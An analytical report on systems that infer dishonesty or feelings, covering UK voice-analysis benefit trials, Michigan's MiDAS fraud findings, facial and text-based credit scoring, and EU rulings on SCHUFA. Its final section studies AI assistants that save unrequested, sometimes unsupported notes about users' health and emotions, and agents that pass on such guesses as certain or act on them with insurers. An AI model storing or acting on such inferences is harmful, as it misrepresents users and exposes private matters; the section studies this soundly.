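Ministry of Truth's blog post *Capita still peddling pseudoscience to local authorities* is hostile but detailed. It quotes the results from the official evaluation, and its author also obtained the underlying data through a freedom of information request.

| Type of call | Trials | Strong positive result | Weak positive result | No positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
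| New claims | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reviews of existing claims | 12 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Changes of circumstances | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 5 | 10 | 8 |

Newspapers, including The Irish Times in *UK drops lie detector plans for welfare cheats*, reported that the technology had succeeded in only five of 23 trials, but left out the ten weak positives.

The blog's figures suggest that the whole process, including the operators' judgement, was somewhat better than guessing. Checks found a problem with about 51% of the high-risk claims. They also found that a little over a fifth of some 5,600 low-risk claimants had received too much money. (The blog calls its two overall figures sensitivity and specificity. As it describes them, however, they are the shares of high-risk and low-risk verdicts that proved correct.)

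Even this modest advantage may not be real. In the second phase, councils fully investigated 1,634 high-risk claimants but never followed up another 1,390, often because staff thought they were obviously genuine. If the 51% applied to the first group and everyone in the second was honest, only about 28% of all high-risk claimants would have had a problem with their claims, not much more than the share among low-risk claimants.

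Results also varied so much between trials that a council buying the system could not know in advance how accurate it would be. In the best trial, more than 90% of the high-risk verdicts were correct, compared with 10% to 15% in the worst. At a job centre in Nottinghamshire, almost two thirds of the applicants initially judged high risk turned out to be genuine, according to a BBC report quoted in Azara Blog's *Government drops phone-based lie detection system in job centres* (2009).

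The software was supposed to detect dishonesty, but a claimant who had misunderstood the form and received too much counted as a success. Around one in 19 of the high-risk claimants whom councils investigated in the second phase had been receiving too little.

Nobody tested the software separately from the script and the operator. The government's evaluation states that it did not explicitly consider "the effectiveness of the technological aspects". Two councils did take part in a blind trial, which any insurer could copy. When a claim went to a second call, an officer who knew nothing about the first call also visited the claimant at home, which reduced the risk that officers would find what they expected to find. Officers also visited 5% of the fast-tracked claimants, which revealed some of the errors among people the system had cleared.

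### Who counted as a cheat

Early publicity was much more favourable than the final evaluation. The NZ Herald reported that Harrow's pilot had exposed 126 benefit cheats in three months and saved £110,000, and in May 2008 a technology news site put the savings at £420,000. Ministry of Truth quotes the assumptions behind the £420,000 figure. Harrow had counted 132 people who refused to complete the voice assessment as would-be cheats. It had also counted 500 people who reported a change in circumstances, even though the process had rated them low risk. The government's data for both phases show just 90 confirmed overpayments in Harrow, and only 16 of those claimants had been rated high risk.

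Harrow, like Allianz, interpreted refusal as guilt without contacting the people who refused, though some of the 132 may well have been cheating. Adams and colleagues wanted to interview claimants who had dropped out and claimants the system had wrongly flagged, but could not get a usable sample of either. All 43 claimants they interviewed had been rated low risk.

Most of these claimants didn't know that software had analysed their voices. The operator had read out a message about "techniques and technology" for preventing fraud, but many took it for the usual notice about recorded calls. Several said they would have been anxious if they had understood. One man with depression and anxiety, who had received a letter inviting him to take part, said he felt nervous throughout the call, as if the council had questioned his legitimate claim "to the highest degree".

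Keeping claimants unaware of the analysis avoids this anxiety, but it also means that they have not meaningfully agreed to it.

### Why the department stopped

The trials cost £2.16 million, including £1.7 million for the second phase, and the evaluation covered 45,000 calls. A government spokeswoman said in 2010 that the technology was "not very good value for money". A year later, the Department for Work and Pensions' *Freedom of Information request 3039/2011* (2011) gave the reason as a lack of evidence that it "worked effectively and consistently in a benefits environment". POST adds that the department planned to deal with claimants online, which made telephone technology less useful.

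The sellers did not accept that the product had failed. A company involved told POST that it worked when councils managed it correctly, and blamed the poor results on inconsistent operation. A consultant for DigiLog, which sold the system in the UK, pointed out that the department had never said it didn't work (Exile on Moan Street, *Government abandons lie detector tests for catching benefit cheats*, 2010, reproducing a Guardian article). The consultant was right about the wording, but a product that works only under ideal management is of little use to an ordinary council, and it was the sellers' job to show that it worked.

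The careful wording left councils free to use the system. Southwark, in London, later said the system had helped catch nearly 4,000 people falsely claiming council tax discounts and had saved £1.4 million in four months. Ministry of Truth notes that without further details, nobody could tell how much of this came from detecting fraud and how much from people changing or withdrawing their claims.

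### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had committed fraud. The agency also used it to search for fraud in claims going back to 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Michigan Dems say they'll tackle fraud scandal at unemployment agency*.

*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) was a lawsuit by people whom MiDAS had accused. A federal appeals court described how the system worked by summarising the claimants' allegations, which it had to accept as true at that stage.

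MiDAS looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. Sometimes it created a mismatch by spreading a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Spreading the earnings gives $400 a week, so the worker appears to have earned wages during nine weeks of unemployment and hidden them.

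The system then sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, which asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. The agency often posted it to an online account that the person no longer used. If the person did not reply within ten days, MiDAS automatically issued a finding of fraud.

Fraud requires intent, and neither piece of evidence is a good indicator of it. Employers make mistakes, as do people filling in forms. Silence is even weaker evidence, though MiDAS treated it as decisive. Someone who found a new job in 2010 had no reason to check an unemployment account in 2014, whether or not they had cheated. If honest and dishonest people are about equally likely to miss the message, a missing reply has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change anyone's opinion.

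Michigan charged a penalty of up to 400% on top of the money it said people owed, so someone accused of fraudulently receiving $1,000 could have to pay $5,000. The agency could take up to a quarter of a person's wages and seize their tax refunds. InsuranceNewsNet reports that nobody verified the system's findings until August 2015, when the agency stopped issuing them automatically.

### What the reviews found

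Between October 2013 and August 2015, the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state later reviewed those findings in stages.

| Cases | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer alone, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Decided by computer alone, later count | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement, partial review | About half of 28,000 | 44% or 47.5% |

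The counts come from different stages of the review and do not add up exactly. The first row is from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), which reports that 20,965 of the 22,427 cases were not fraudulent. If the later count includes those cases, about 74% of the remaining fraud findings were wrong. The well-known 93% figure therefore describes the first batch and overstates the error rate for the whole system, although 85% is still high.

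The last row suggests that adding a human doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) explains that in these cases the computer first identified a possible fraud, and staff then contacted the claimant. The agency's progress report in May 2017 gave a reversal rate of 47.5%, while the Associated Press (2017) reported about 44% on the same day. Both figures are much lower than 85%, but staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so their involvement may not account for the whole improvement. They still wrongly accused almost half of the people whose cases the state had reviewed, perhaps because they started from the computer's flag and looked for reasons to confirm it.

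The review concerned fraud, so a reversal does not prove that the person received the right amount. Some people may have received too much through an honest mistake, which the automated process failed to distinguish from fraud.

The agency could have noticed the problem sooner. Unemployment lawyers saw a huge rise in appeals from people accused of fraud. But the agency's income from penalties and interest made the system look successful, even though a false accusation brought in as much money as a true one. The 400% penalty made these sums large, and the fund that held them grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million over four years, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M*.

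### Apologies and settlements

In January 2017, Wanda Stokes, who ran the state department responsible for the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, told the Associated Press (2017), "I really feel horrible about this whole situation." At least 20,000 people had been falsely accused. In February, the agency settled a federal lawsuit. According to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agreement codified changes made after the automatic decisions ended. By August, the state had completed its review and was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

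A separate class action in the state courts sought damages for what people went through while their money was missing, which refunds did not cover. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could sue the state for money when it violated their right to due process under the state constitution. That October, nine years after MiDAS began issuing fraud findings, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case.

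## Credit decisions

Lenders eventually find out which borrowers repaid, so they can test whether a facial expression, a phrase or a personality test predicts default. But repayment does not show what a borrower intended. Someone who never intended to repay and someone who couldn't repay after losing a job both appear in the records as defaults. A model trained on those records predicts default, even if the company calls its output "honesty" or "willingness to pay".

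### Faces in online loan interviews

Ping An, a large Chinese financial group, has assessed loan applicants by video since 2016. It later introduced an automated interviewer that looks for micro-expressions, which are brief, involuntary facial movements. The software detects 54 such movements and supplements other fraud checks, according to Biometric Update's *Banks in China testing facial micro expression detection for fraud reduction*.

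In 2018, Lee Yuan Siong, one of Ping An's deputy chief executives, told the Financial Times that the technology had reduced credit losses by 60%. PYMNTS, reporting on the interview, added that a flag led to extra scrutiny and that Ping An did not rely on the software alone. TechNode's *Chinese banks start scanning borrowers’ facial movements* (2018) described the system as still being tested. Lee did not say what the 60% was measured against. Losses also fall when a lender refuses more people or gets better at spotting false identities. To know how much the facial analysis contributed, Ping An would need to compare its results with those for a random group of applicants whose faces it did not analyse.

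By 2019, applicants for larger loans were answering questions on video for 10 to 15 minutes while software analysed their expressions, according to Fintech Nexus' *Ping An Uses Facial Recognition to Assess Risk*. This suggests that the analysis was routine, at least at that time. Fintech Nexus also reports that Ping An had lent more than $72 billion using facial recognition. That figure is weak evidence of how widely micro-expressions were analysed, because facial recognition also includes checking applicants' identities.

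The evidence for other lenders is thinner. Standard Chartered's chief information officer in China said in 2018 that the bank was testing a system that "acts like a lie-detector". A manager at a Ping An subsidiary told the South China Morning Post that lenders in Hong Kong could use micro-expression recognition, but that was a sales pitch and is not evidence that any of them used it.

Expressions may still predict repayment. Chang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A good sketch is better than a long speech*, analysed videos of people applying for consumer loans. Borrowers who showed more happiness were less likely to fall behind on repayments, and those who showed more fear were more likely to. Chang and colleagues relate this to how adequate and certain the borrowers' future income was. If they are right, a frightened applicant may have good reason to worry about losing her job, but a bank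 using the software as a lie detector would record her fear as dishonesty.

### What borrowers write

The best study of language and loan default is *When Words Sweat* (Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein, 2019). It used loan requests from Prosper, an American website where people lent money to one another. Borrowers could write whatever they liked in a text box. Of the 122,479 requests posted between April 2007 and October 2008, lenders funded 19,446, and about a third of those loans ended in default.

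The researchers reduced each text to its use of 1,052 common words and word pairs, along with measures such as length and spelling mistakes. They trained five statistical models on nine tenths of the loans, combined their predictions into one, and tested it on the rest. They rotated the test group until every loan had been in it, and repeated the procedure ten times. The results below are AUC scores, which measure how often a defaulter is ranked as riskier than a borrower who repaid. Guessing would score 50%.

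| Information the model used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Text only | 66.7% |
| Financial and demographic data | 70.7% |
| Both | 72.6% |

Even a gain of about two points could be worth money. Netzer and colleagues picked the 1,000 most promising loans, once using the text and once without it, and assumed an investment of $1,000 in each loan. The selection that used the text would have earned $57,571 more. The text helped most with borrowers who had the lowest credit grades.

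The comparison differs slightly from the one a lender would face, because the demographic data included race, age and gender, as judged from borrowers' photographs, and American law forbids lenders to use these in credit decisions. The researchers included them to find out what the text added. If a lender leaves them out, as it must, the text might partly act as a proxy for them. Some of the predictive words are themselves sensitive because they concern religion, divorce and children.

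Defaulters were twice as likely as borrowers who repaid in full to use the word "god" in their loan requests. A third of loans ended in default, so a lender who knew nothing else about the borrowers who used the word could expect about half of them to repay in full.

Netzer and colleagues also found that defaulters wrote in a style that earlier research had associated with liars, such as using more words about other people and more verbs in the present and future tenses. But nobody checked whether the Prosper borrowers were telling the truth. Defaulters were also more likely to mention stress, divorce, child support and payday loans, and a borrower who mentions these may be honestly explaining why the loan will be hard to repay.

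The researchers state that they "do not claim that defaulting borrowers were intentionally deceptive". They suggest that the style may reflect borrowers' doubts about whether they could repay, and they acknowledge that some unmeasured factor could explain both the words and the defaults. Yet American Banker's *Can words used in loan applications reveal creditworthiness?* credited them with the view that one borrower's sob story "may be a sign of his intent to deceive the lender". The article thus turned a forecast of default into a suspicion of fraud, much as stress became "high deception risk" in the driver's file. It also reported that few US lenders were analysing text at the time and that the practice was more common in less regulated markets.

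### Personality tests and people without credit histories

Lenders' best argument for using unusual data is that it can help people whom ordinary credit checks leave out. Someone who has never had a bank loan has no record of repaying one, so a bank may refuse them even if they are reliable.

The Entrepreneurial Finance Lab (EFL), later LenddoEFL, developed a test of personality, intelligence and integrity for this purpose. It compared people who had defaulted with people who had not, and owners of more and less profitable businesses, to find characteristics that differed between the groups. EFL expected the integrity questions to reveal willingness to repay, separately from ability. Arráiz, Bruhn and Stucchi (2016) published the first outside study of the test's predictions, *Psychometrics as a Tool to Improve Credit Information*. They noted that the only evidence linking the integrity questions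 to willingness to repay came from EFL itself.

They studied a pilot that began in 2012 at Peru's fifth-largest commercial bank. Small business owners took the 45-minute test when they applied for a loan, and the bank offered one to anyone who passed either the test or its usual credit check. The table gives the share of each group who fell more than 90 days behind on a debt within a year.

| | Passed both | Passed only the usual check | Passed only the test |
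|---|---|---|---|
| Had borrowed from a bank or similar lender | 14.5% (523 people) | 23.1% (644) | 43.7% (142) |
| Had not | 20.7% (136) | 20.0% (216) | 16.6% (16) |

Among experienced borrowers who passed the usual check, the test detected some extra risk. It failed about 66% of those who later fell badly behind on repayments and 53% of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. But when the usual check rejected borrowers whom the test passed, the usual check was more reliable.

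Arráiz and colleagues concluded that the test could let banks lend to some newcomers they would otherwise reject, without adding risk. That conclusion depends on the 16 people in the bottom right corner. The margin of error for this group runs from about 26 percentage points better than other newcomers to 18 points worse, so the test might have picked excellent borrowers or poor ones. Among the 352 newcomers who passed the usual check, those who failed the test did no worse than those who passed it.

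Whether such a test widens access also depends on the bank's rule for using it. The Peruvian bank accepted people who passed either check, which led it to make offers to 16 extra newcomers. If it had required both, it would have turned away 216 newcomers it had already approved, with no visible reduction in risk. IDB Invest (2018), part of a regional development bank, guaranteed some of the Peruvian bank's new lending, which gave it some protection against the cost of experimenting.

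Analyzing the text of loan requests could have a similar effect on access to credit. Lenders using Netzer and colleagues' model would have funded 21,631 of the 103,033 requests that were rejected on Prosper, but nobody knows how many of those applicants would have repaid. A lender could find out by making small loans to a random sample of the people it normally refuses. It should also count the people it newly refuses because of the text, since lenders using the same model would have turned down about 40% of the loans that were funded.

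### Voices and debt collection

A lender that scores applicants' voices for stress or honesty faces the problems already described for insurance claims. If the scores predicted repayment, the lender would be justified in using them to forecast default, but not in recording an applicant as "deceptive."

In debt collection, records of who paid can also mislead. Suppose a collector trains software on past calls to find people who are "willing to pay". Some of those who paid could afford to, while others gave in to pressure and skipped the rent. The software would learn to label both groups as willing, and the collector might then press hardest on the people least able to resist.

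A "vulnerability" score meant to direct help to people in difficulty misses those who sound calm. A debt collector should therefore offer help to every caller and use the score only to prompt a second offer. If a low score can disqualify someone from a payment plan, they can be refused one without being asked whether they are in difficulty.

### How one score follows a borrower

A credit bureau's score can affect a person at many lenders. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates the probability of a person's future behaviour, such as repaying a loan. It puts the person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes the person will behave as that group has. It then sends the score to a lender, which may apply a cut-off.

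German law describes credit scores such as SCHUFA's as concerning a person's "ability and willingness to pay". These scores are not emotion recognition, but willingness is a state of mind. A low probability of repayment cannot show whether a person lacks the willingness or the money to pay.

Suppose the bureau underrates a reliable borrower. Three lenders buy the same score and refuse her, and a fourth charges her a higher rate. If the extra cost makes her miss a payment, the bureau records it and her score falls again. The first score now looks accurate, although it helped cause the missed payment. On Prosper, loans with higher interest rates ended in default more often, even among borrowers with the same credit grade. Netzer and colleagues take this as a sign that lenders judged risk fairly well. But higher rates also make loans harder to repay, and these figures are consistent with both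 explanations.

Refusals can also end up in the data used to train later models, as the driver's label could. A record that reads "refused: score below cut-off" would at least be true, unlike one that reads "refused: unwilling to pay".

How long credit bureaus may keep records of missed payments is disputed across Europe. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on the question in December 2025, and the law firm Freshfields says the judgment strengthens lenders' ability to manage risk (*Federal Court of Justice strengthens credit risk management with landmark data retention*, 2026).

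### When a score counts as a decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

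The argument depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. With some exceptions, the article prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA maintained that it only supplied a number.

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice rejected that position for cases where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It reasoned as follows:

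1. The word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
2. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, by profiling a person.
3. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score therefore affected the person significantly.

The court was also worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender counted as making a decision, the borrower would have a right to an explanation but no way to get it, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score and lenders generally do not know it.

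Under the ruling, such a score is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that contains safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The same reasoning seems to cover a company that sells face or voice scores, if a lender relies on them as heavily.

SCHUFA welcomed the judgment. It said its customers' "overwhelming feedback" was that scores mattered but were generally not the only decisive factor, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Benchmark for creditworthiness court restricts influence of Schufa score*. The Court of Justice had relied on the German court's description of what lenders do, so another court could hear different evidence and reach a different result (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

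An auditor can measure this reliance by checking how often staff approve applicants who score below the lender's cut-off. If staff approve eight out of 1,000, they are effectively deciding by the score alone, even if the lender's written policy describes it as one factor among many. If staff approve 300, they are evidently using other information.

### What explanation a refused customer is owed

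In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract. The credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had concluded from an automated assessment that she could not be relied on to pay. When she asked why, the bureau told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

The information it did give her appeared to be wrong. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) records that this information, which included a score, showed her credit standing as very good. But the profiling that the phone company relied on had rated her as not creditworthy. She did not know the real reason for the refusal, so she could not contest it.

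A court-appointed expert in Vienna thought the woman who had been scored should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year. The Court of Justice held instead that she had a right to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough.

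One suitable way to explain an automated credit decision is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its judgment. If a bureau considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must show that part to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

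Langenbucher and Bauer, in *The European Court of Justice strengthens consumer rights in credit scoring*, ask whether the ruling makes scoring more transparent. The ruling should help with recorded facts. If the bureau tells CK that she would have passed with three years at her address instead of one, she can use an old lease to prove that its data is wrong.

An inferred mental state is much harder to contest. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she would have passed if its software had detected less fear in her face. She has no document that shows how she felt during the interview. The explanation might describe the model accurately and still give her nothing to correct. She would need evidence about whether the software measures fear and why fear should count against her. An account of how her data affected the score does not provide that evidence.

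### The rulings since

Courts and regulators have disagreed about how far the SCHUFA judgment reaches. In March 2025, a regional court in Bamberg ruled an earlier version of SCHUFA's automated scoring unlawful, and a court in Bremen later ruled against automated scores that have a negative legal effect on the person, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*. In September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority found that the credit bureau KSV1870 had also used fully automated scoring unlawfully, according to PPC Land's *German court permits telecoms to share customer data with SCHUFA for fraud*.

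The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had referred OQ's case to the Court of Justice, ruled that SCHUFA must explain the factors and weights behind a consumer's score of 85.96%. A lender had rejected the consumer's loan application (PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*). An explanation matters here because most people would think 85.96% was a good score.

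The Higher Regional Court of Stuttgart sided with SCHUFA, holding that calculating a score is profiling but not an automated decision, according to Reed Smith's *IT Data Protection Update Germany*.

On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice overturned four judgments from Dresden about what SCHUFA must disclose and sent the cases back for another hearing, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Nicolas (2026) explains in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that the deciding question is whether the company that received the score relied heavily on it in making its decision. For now, SCHUFA does not have to give the four people any more information.

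This test is awkward for consumers because the lender holds the evidence of how it uses scores. According to *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026), the court also strengthened consumers' position on proof. How much that helps will depend partly on what the Dresden court accepts as evidence.

Lenders have reason to prepare for either outcome. PwC Legal advises financial firms that rely on bureau scores to make sure they comply with Article 22 and tell consumers how scores influence credit decisions. Records of each score, the cut-off and the reasons staff gave for departing from it can show whether anyone exercised judgement, and a lender without them may be unable to prove that a person made the decision.

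## AI assistants that store or report what they infer about users

People tell AI assistants about their debts, illnesses and quarrels, usually while asking for help with something else. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other assistants can save notes about these conversations and use them later.

Suppose the driver whose claim the insurer held asks her assistant what happens when an insurer thinks a customer has lied. The assistant answers the question and saves a note: "User is worried about being caught lying to her insurer." She is worried, but about being accused of a lie she did not tell. The note gets from one conversation to the next like this:

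1. A language model reads her message and picks out something that might be useful later.
2. It writes a sentence about her and saves it in a memory store.
3. When she starts a new conversation, the program retrieves the sentence and adds it to the text that the model reads before answering.
4. Any other tool or agent with access to the store can read the same sentence.

If she had asked the assistant to remember that she lives in Leeds, it would have saved that as the same kind of sentence as its inference about her. Neither note would show whether she had stated the information or the model had inferred it.

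### What ChatGPT remembers

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 2,050 real ChatGPT memory entries. The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, who obtained their own data under the GDPR and donated it. Only 65 of them had any entries.

The researchers found that ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without an explicit request. They searched the message before each entry for terms such as "remember", "save" and "note that", and found a request in 84 cases. The search might have missed requests worded differently, such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", so the true share may be a little lower. OpenAI's rules allow ChatGPT to save details without being asked if they might be useful later.

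The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the entries, and it labeled 52% of them as containing psychological content. On a sample, its labels matched the researchers' own 93% of the time. The category is broad. Almost three quarters of these entries contained a desire, which could be a preference or a goal, and 14%, or about 150 entries, contained an emotion. One of those was about a user who had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. ChatGPT had also saved health information about 35% of the participants, although OpenAI says it trains the system not to save sensitive details unless the user asks.

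The most reassuring figure, that 84% of the memories were "directly grounded" in what users had said, comes from counting words. The researchers calculated the share of each entry's words that also appeared in the user's history, and the average was 84%. When they compared entries only with the message that had triggered them, it was 47%. The history also included earlier memory entries, so an entry that repeated an old mistake would score well. For example, if a user writes "I am not depressed" and ChatGPT saves "User is depressed", the false entry could score 100% if earlier entries contain the words "User is".

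The other 16% therefore consists of unmatched words, and many of them may be harmless paraphrases. A second test is more informative. The researchers asked GPT-4o to judge how well each user's history supported each entry:

| Verdict | Share of entries | An entry of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% | A user who wants questions for a job interview "is preparing for a job interview" |
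| Logically inferred | 14% | A user who wants cheap meals for more energy wants to improve his energy through diet |
| Weakly supported | 5% | A user who asks for bands like Nirvana "likes Nirvana" |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% | A user's name, which does not appear in the message |

About 470 entries fall into the last three rows. Some of them were probably correct, because the judge could not see files that users had uploaded. The name in the last row may have come from a file uploaded with the message. Two researchers checked 50 of the verdicts and agreed with the judge about 94% of the time.

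Neither test shows whether an entry is true of the user. If someone asks about a friend's panic attacks without mentioning the friend, the assistant could store a memory that the conversation supports but that is wrong. One user asked ChatGPT to change a person's occupation to something more interesting, and ChatGPT stored an entry that the person was now a creative director at a sustainable fashion brand. The person was presumably fictional, but the entry omits that.

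Dash and colleagues also trained models to rewrite questions so that they reveal less about the user. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies for quitting. More than 94% of the rewritten questions prevented the sensitive detail from being attributed to the user. But an assistant sometimes needs the personal detail to give good advice.

### Which guesses users accept

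Asking users is the obvious way to check such inferences. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) did this with 18 regular ChatGPT users. They built a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history and generates guesses that go further than a typical memory entry. For example, if someone asks for help with a sick-leave email and says she can still send a client's files tonight, the tool might infer that she feels pressure to work while ill.

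Each participant rated about 12 inferences. Participants chose half, and the tool added others that it scored as especially sensitive. Participants considered 77% of the 215 inferences accurate and 16% inaccurate. These figures do not measure ChatGPT's error rate, because the tool made the inferences and the selection was not random.

Most of the 18 participants were more curious than upset, and average comfort was about 4 out of 5, but 14 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. In 22 cases, they were uncomfortable with something they considered wrong. One participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Another objected, "I only asked you one time," after the tool treated her single request as a habit.

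In 15 cases the inference was accurate but the participant did not want it to come up, as one would expect from Prégent's argument about emotional privacy. Surprise made intrusive inferences more uncomfortable. Those that people expected had an average comfort rating of 3.17, compared with 1.74 for those that surprised them.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the AI company improving its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside services that would act on the inference. Participants tended to see the AI company as one they had chosen to deal with. There were only 18 participants, most of whom used AI daily, so the exact averages are weak evidence about the general public, but the drop between the company and outsiders was the largest effect in these ratings.

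### Two designs for remembering feelings

Some researchers want assistants to keep better track of how users feel. DAM-LLM, a system that Lu and Li (2025) present in *Dynamic Affective Memory Management for Personalized LLM Agents*, stores positive, negative and neutral scores for a user's feelings about a particular thing, such as the taste of coffee. Each new statement changes the scores through a weighted average:

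new score = (old score × W + score of the statement × S) / (W + S)

W is the weight of the evidence so far, and S is the strength of the new statement. This weighting sensibly prevents one casual remark from overturning a long history, but it also makes the system slow to register a real change. In one test, the positive score for coffee reached 0.86 with a weight of 22.4. If the user then stopped liking coffee and made a statement that scored 0.1 with a strength of 1, the formula would lower the positive score only to 0.83. It would take 21 such statements to bring it below 0.5.

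The system also calculates entropy, a measure of how evenly the three scores are spread. Entropy is 0 if one score is 1 and the others are 0, and about 1.58 if all three are equal. The system can discard a new statement as too uncertain if its entropy exceeds 1.4. If someone says they are both thrilled about a new job and dreading it, the statement might score 0.4 positive, 0.4 negative and 0.2 neutral. Its entropy would be 1.52, so the system could discard it even though it clearly expresses mixed feelings.

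Lu and Li's update method made the memory 64% to 71% smaller. GPT-4 wrote the test conversations and also judged the replies, rating the system's as more personal than those of a comparison system. Lu and Li did not compare the stored scores with a real person's feelings.

QUMem (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) infers a "user state" only when the user asks for something. It stores three kinds of memory: facts (e.g. the user joined a swimming club), preferences (she likes supportive classes) and "insights" (she tends to choose low-pressure exercise). When a request arrives, one agent works out what the system needs to know about the user, a second plans the search, and a third combines the results into a user state. Another model then uses that state to write the reply.

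QUMem infers the user's state at the last moment, so it can use recent evidence, and it links each memory to the conversation it came from. But the stored insights are already inferences about the user's character, and the memory record has no field for how likely they are to be right. With GPT-4o-mini, QUMem answered 61% of the questions on a personalisation benchmark correctly, compared with 53% for the next-best system. It scored 80% on recalling facts that users had shared and 59% on applying information about them to new situations.

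### When one agent reads another agent's guess

QUMem's agents depend on one another's work, so an early mistake can affect every later step. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) describes one version of this problem, a "confidence inflation cascade", in which one step treats another's low-confidence output as high-confidence. For example, one agent might write that a user "may be anxious about money", and the next might plan a budget for an anxious user.

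Mishra created some test cases by deleting hedges such as "possibly" and "may be" from the intermediate outputs of a question-answering system, so the study did not measure how often agents drop such hedges on their own. Other test cases contained planted false documents or misleading hints. A monitoring system called CHARM caught 89% of all the planted errors early and wrongly flagged about 5% of clean runs. Asking the model to review its own final answer caught only 13%, because the later steps were consistent with the earlier mistake. On one dataset, the part of CHARM that checks only for rising confidence caught 38% when used alone.

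In a small additional test, CHARM flagged 38 of 50 runs that had gone wrong naturally. A manual check found that 34 looked like real cascades. All 50 runs had ended in a wrong answer, so the test can't show how often later agents correct an early mistake.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, measured how errors changed across 500 chains in which two or three language models took turns revising an answer about a textbook topic, such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported or false claims. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.42 to 0.27. Of the claims they tracked between one agent and the next, 35% were errors that were corrected, 19% were errors that became weaker, 21% were errors that survived, and 7% were errors that got worse. Accuracy nevertheless fell from 0.789 to 0.769, partly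 because the agents also removed or spoiled some correct claims.

Part of the improvement may come from the choice of models. The average scores for each model match those for each position in the chain, so GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and a Llama model always went third. In separate tests with different orders, the final score ranged from 0.26 to 0.34, and it was worst (0.34) when GPT-5.3 went last. Even 0.34 is better than the 0.42 GPT-5.3 scored when it went first, so the chains seem to have removed errors.

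This result may not carry over to claims about users. A second model can correct a false statement about photosynthesis because it learned about photosynthesis in training, but it has no independent information about whether the driver is afraid of being caught or of being disbelieved. Unless it can read her original message or ask her, it can only detect that the note lacks evidence. In a test on personal claims, users would need to judge the result, as they did in Monteiro and colleagues' study.

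Jamshidi and colleagues also describe errors with an equation in which each agent's error score equals α times the previous score, plus a contribution from the original question and some random noise. If α is between −1 and 1, errors level off instead of growing without limit. For example, if α is 0.5 and the question contributes 0.1, the score would settle around 0.2. The researchers did not fit the equation to their data and left estimating α to future work, so the paper's evidence comes only from the measured scores, and the equation is an assumption about how chains behave.

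### Agents that act on what they remember

A wrong memory usually does little harm if it only leads to an irrelevant suggestion. The harm can be greater when an agent spends the user's money or deals with a company on the user's behalf. An agent that has stored "User likes Nirvana" could buy something the user doesn't want. The driver's agent might tell an insurer's agent that she is worried about being caught lying, or accept a low offer because it predicts that she will want the matter closed.

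Monteiro and colleagues point out that users already delegate tasks to agents that can act on or share personal information, and that OpenAI has introduced advertisements based on conversation context. The low comfort rating for outside services was for a hypothetical use, because no agent in the study acted on the inferences.

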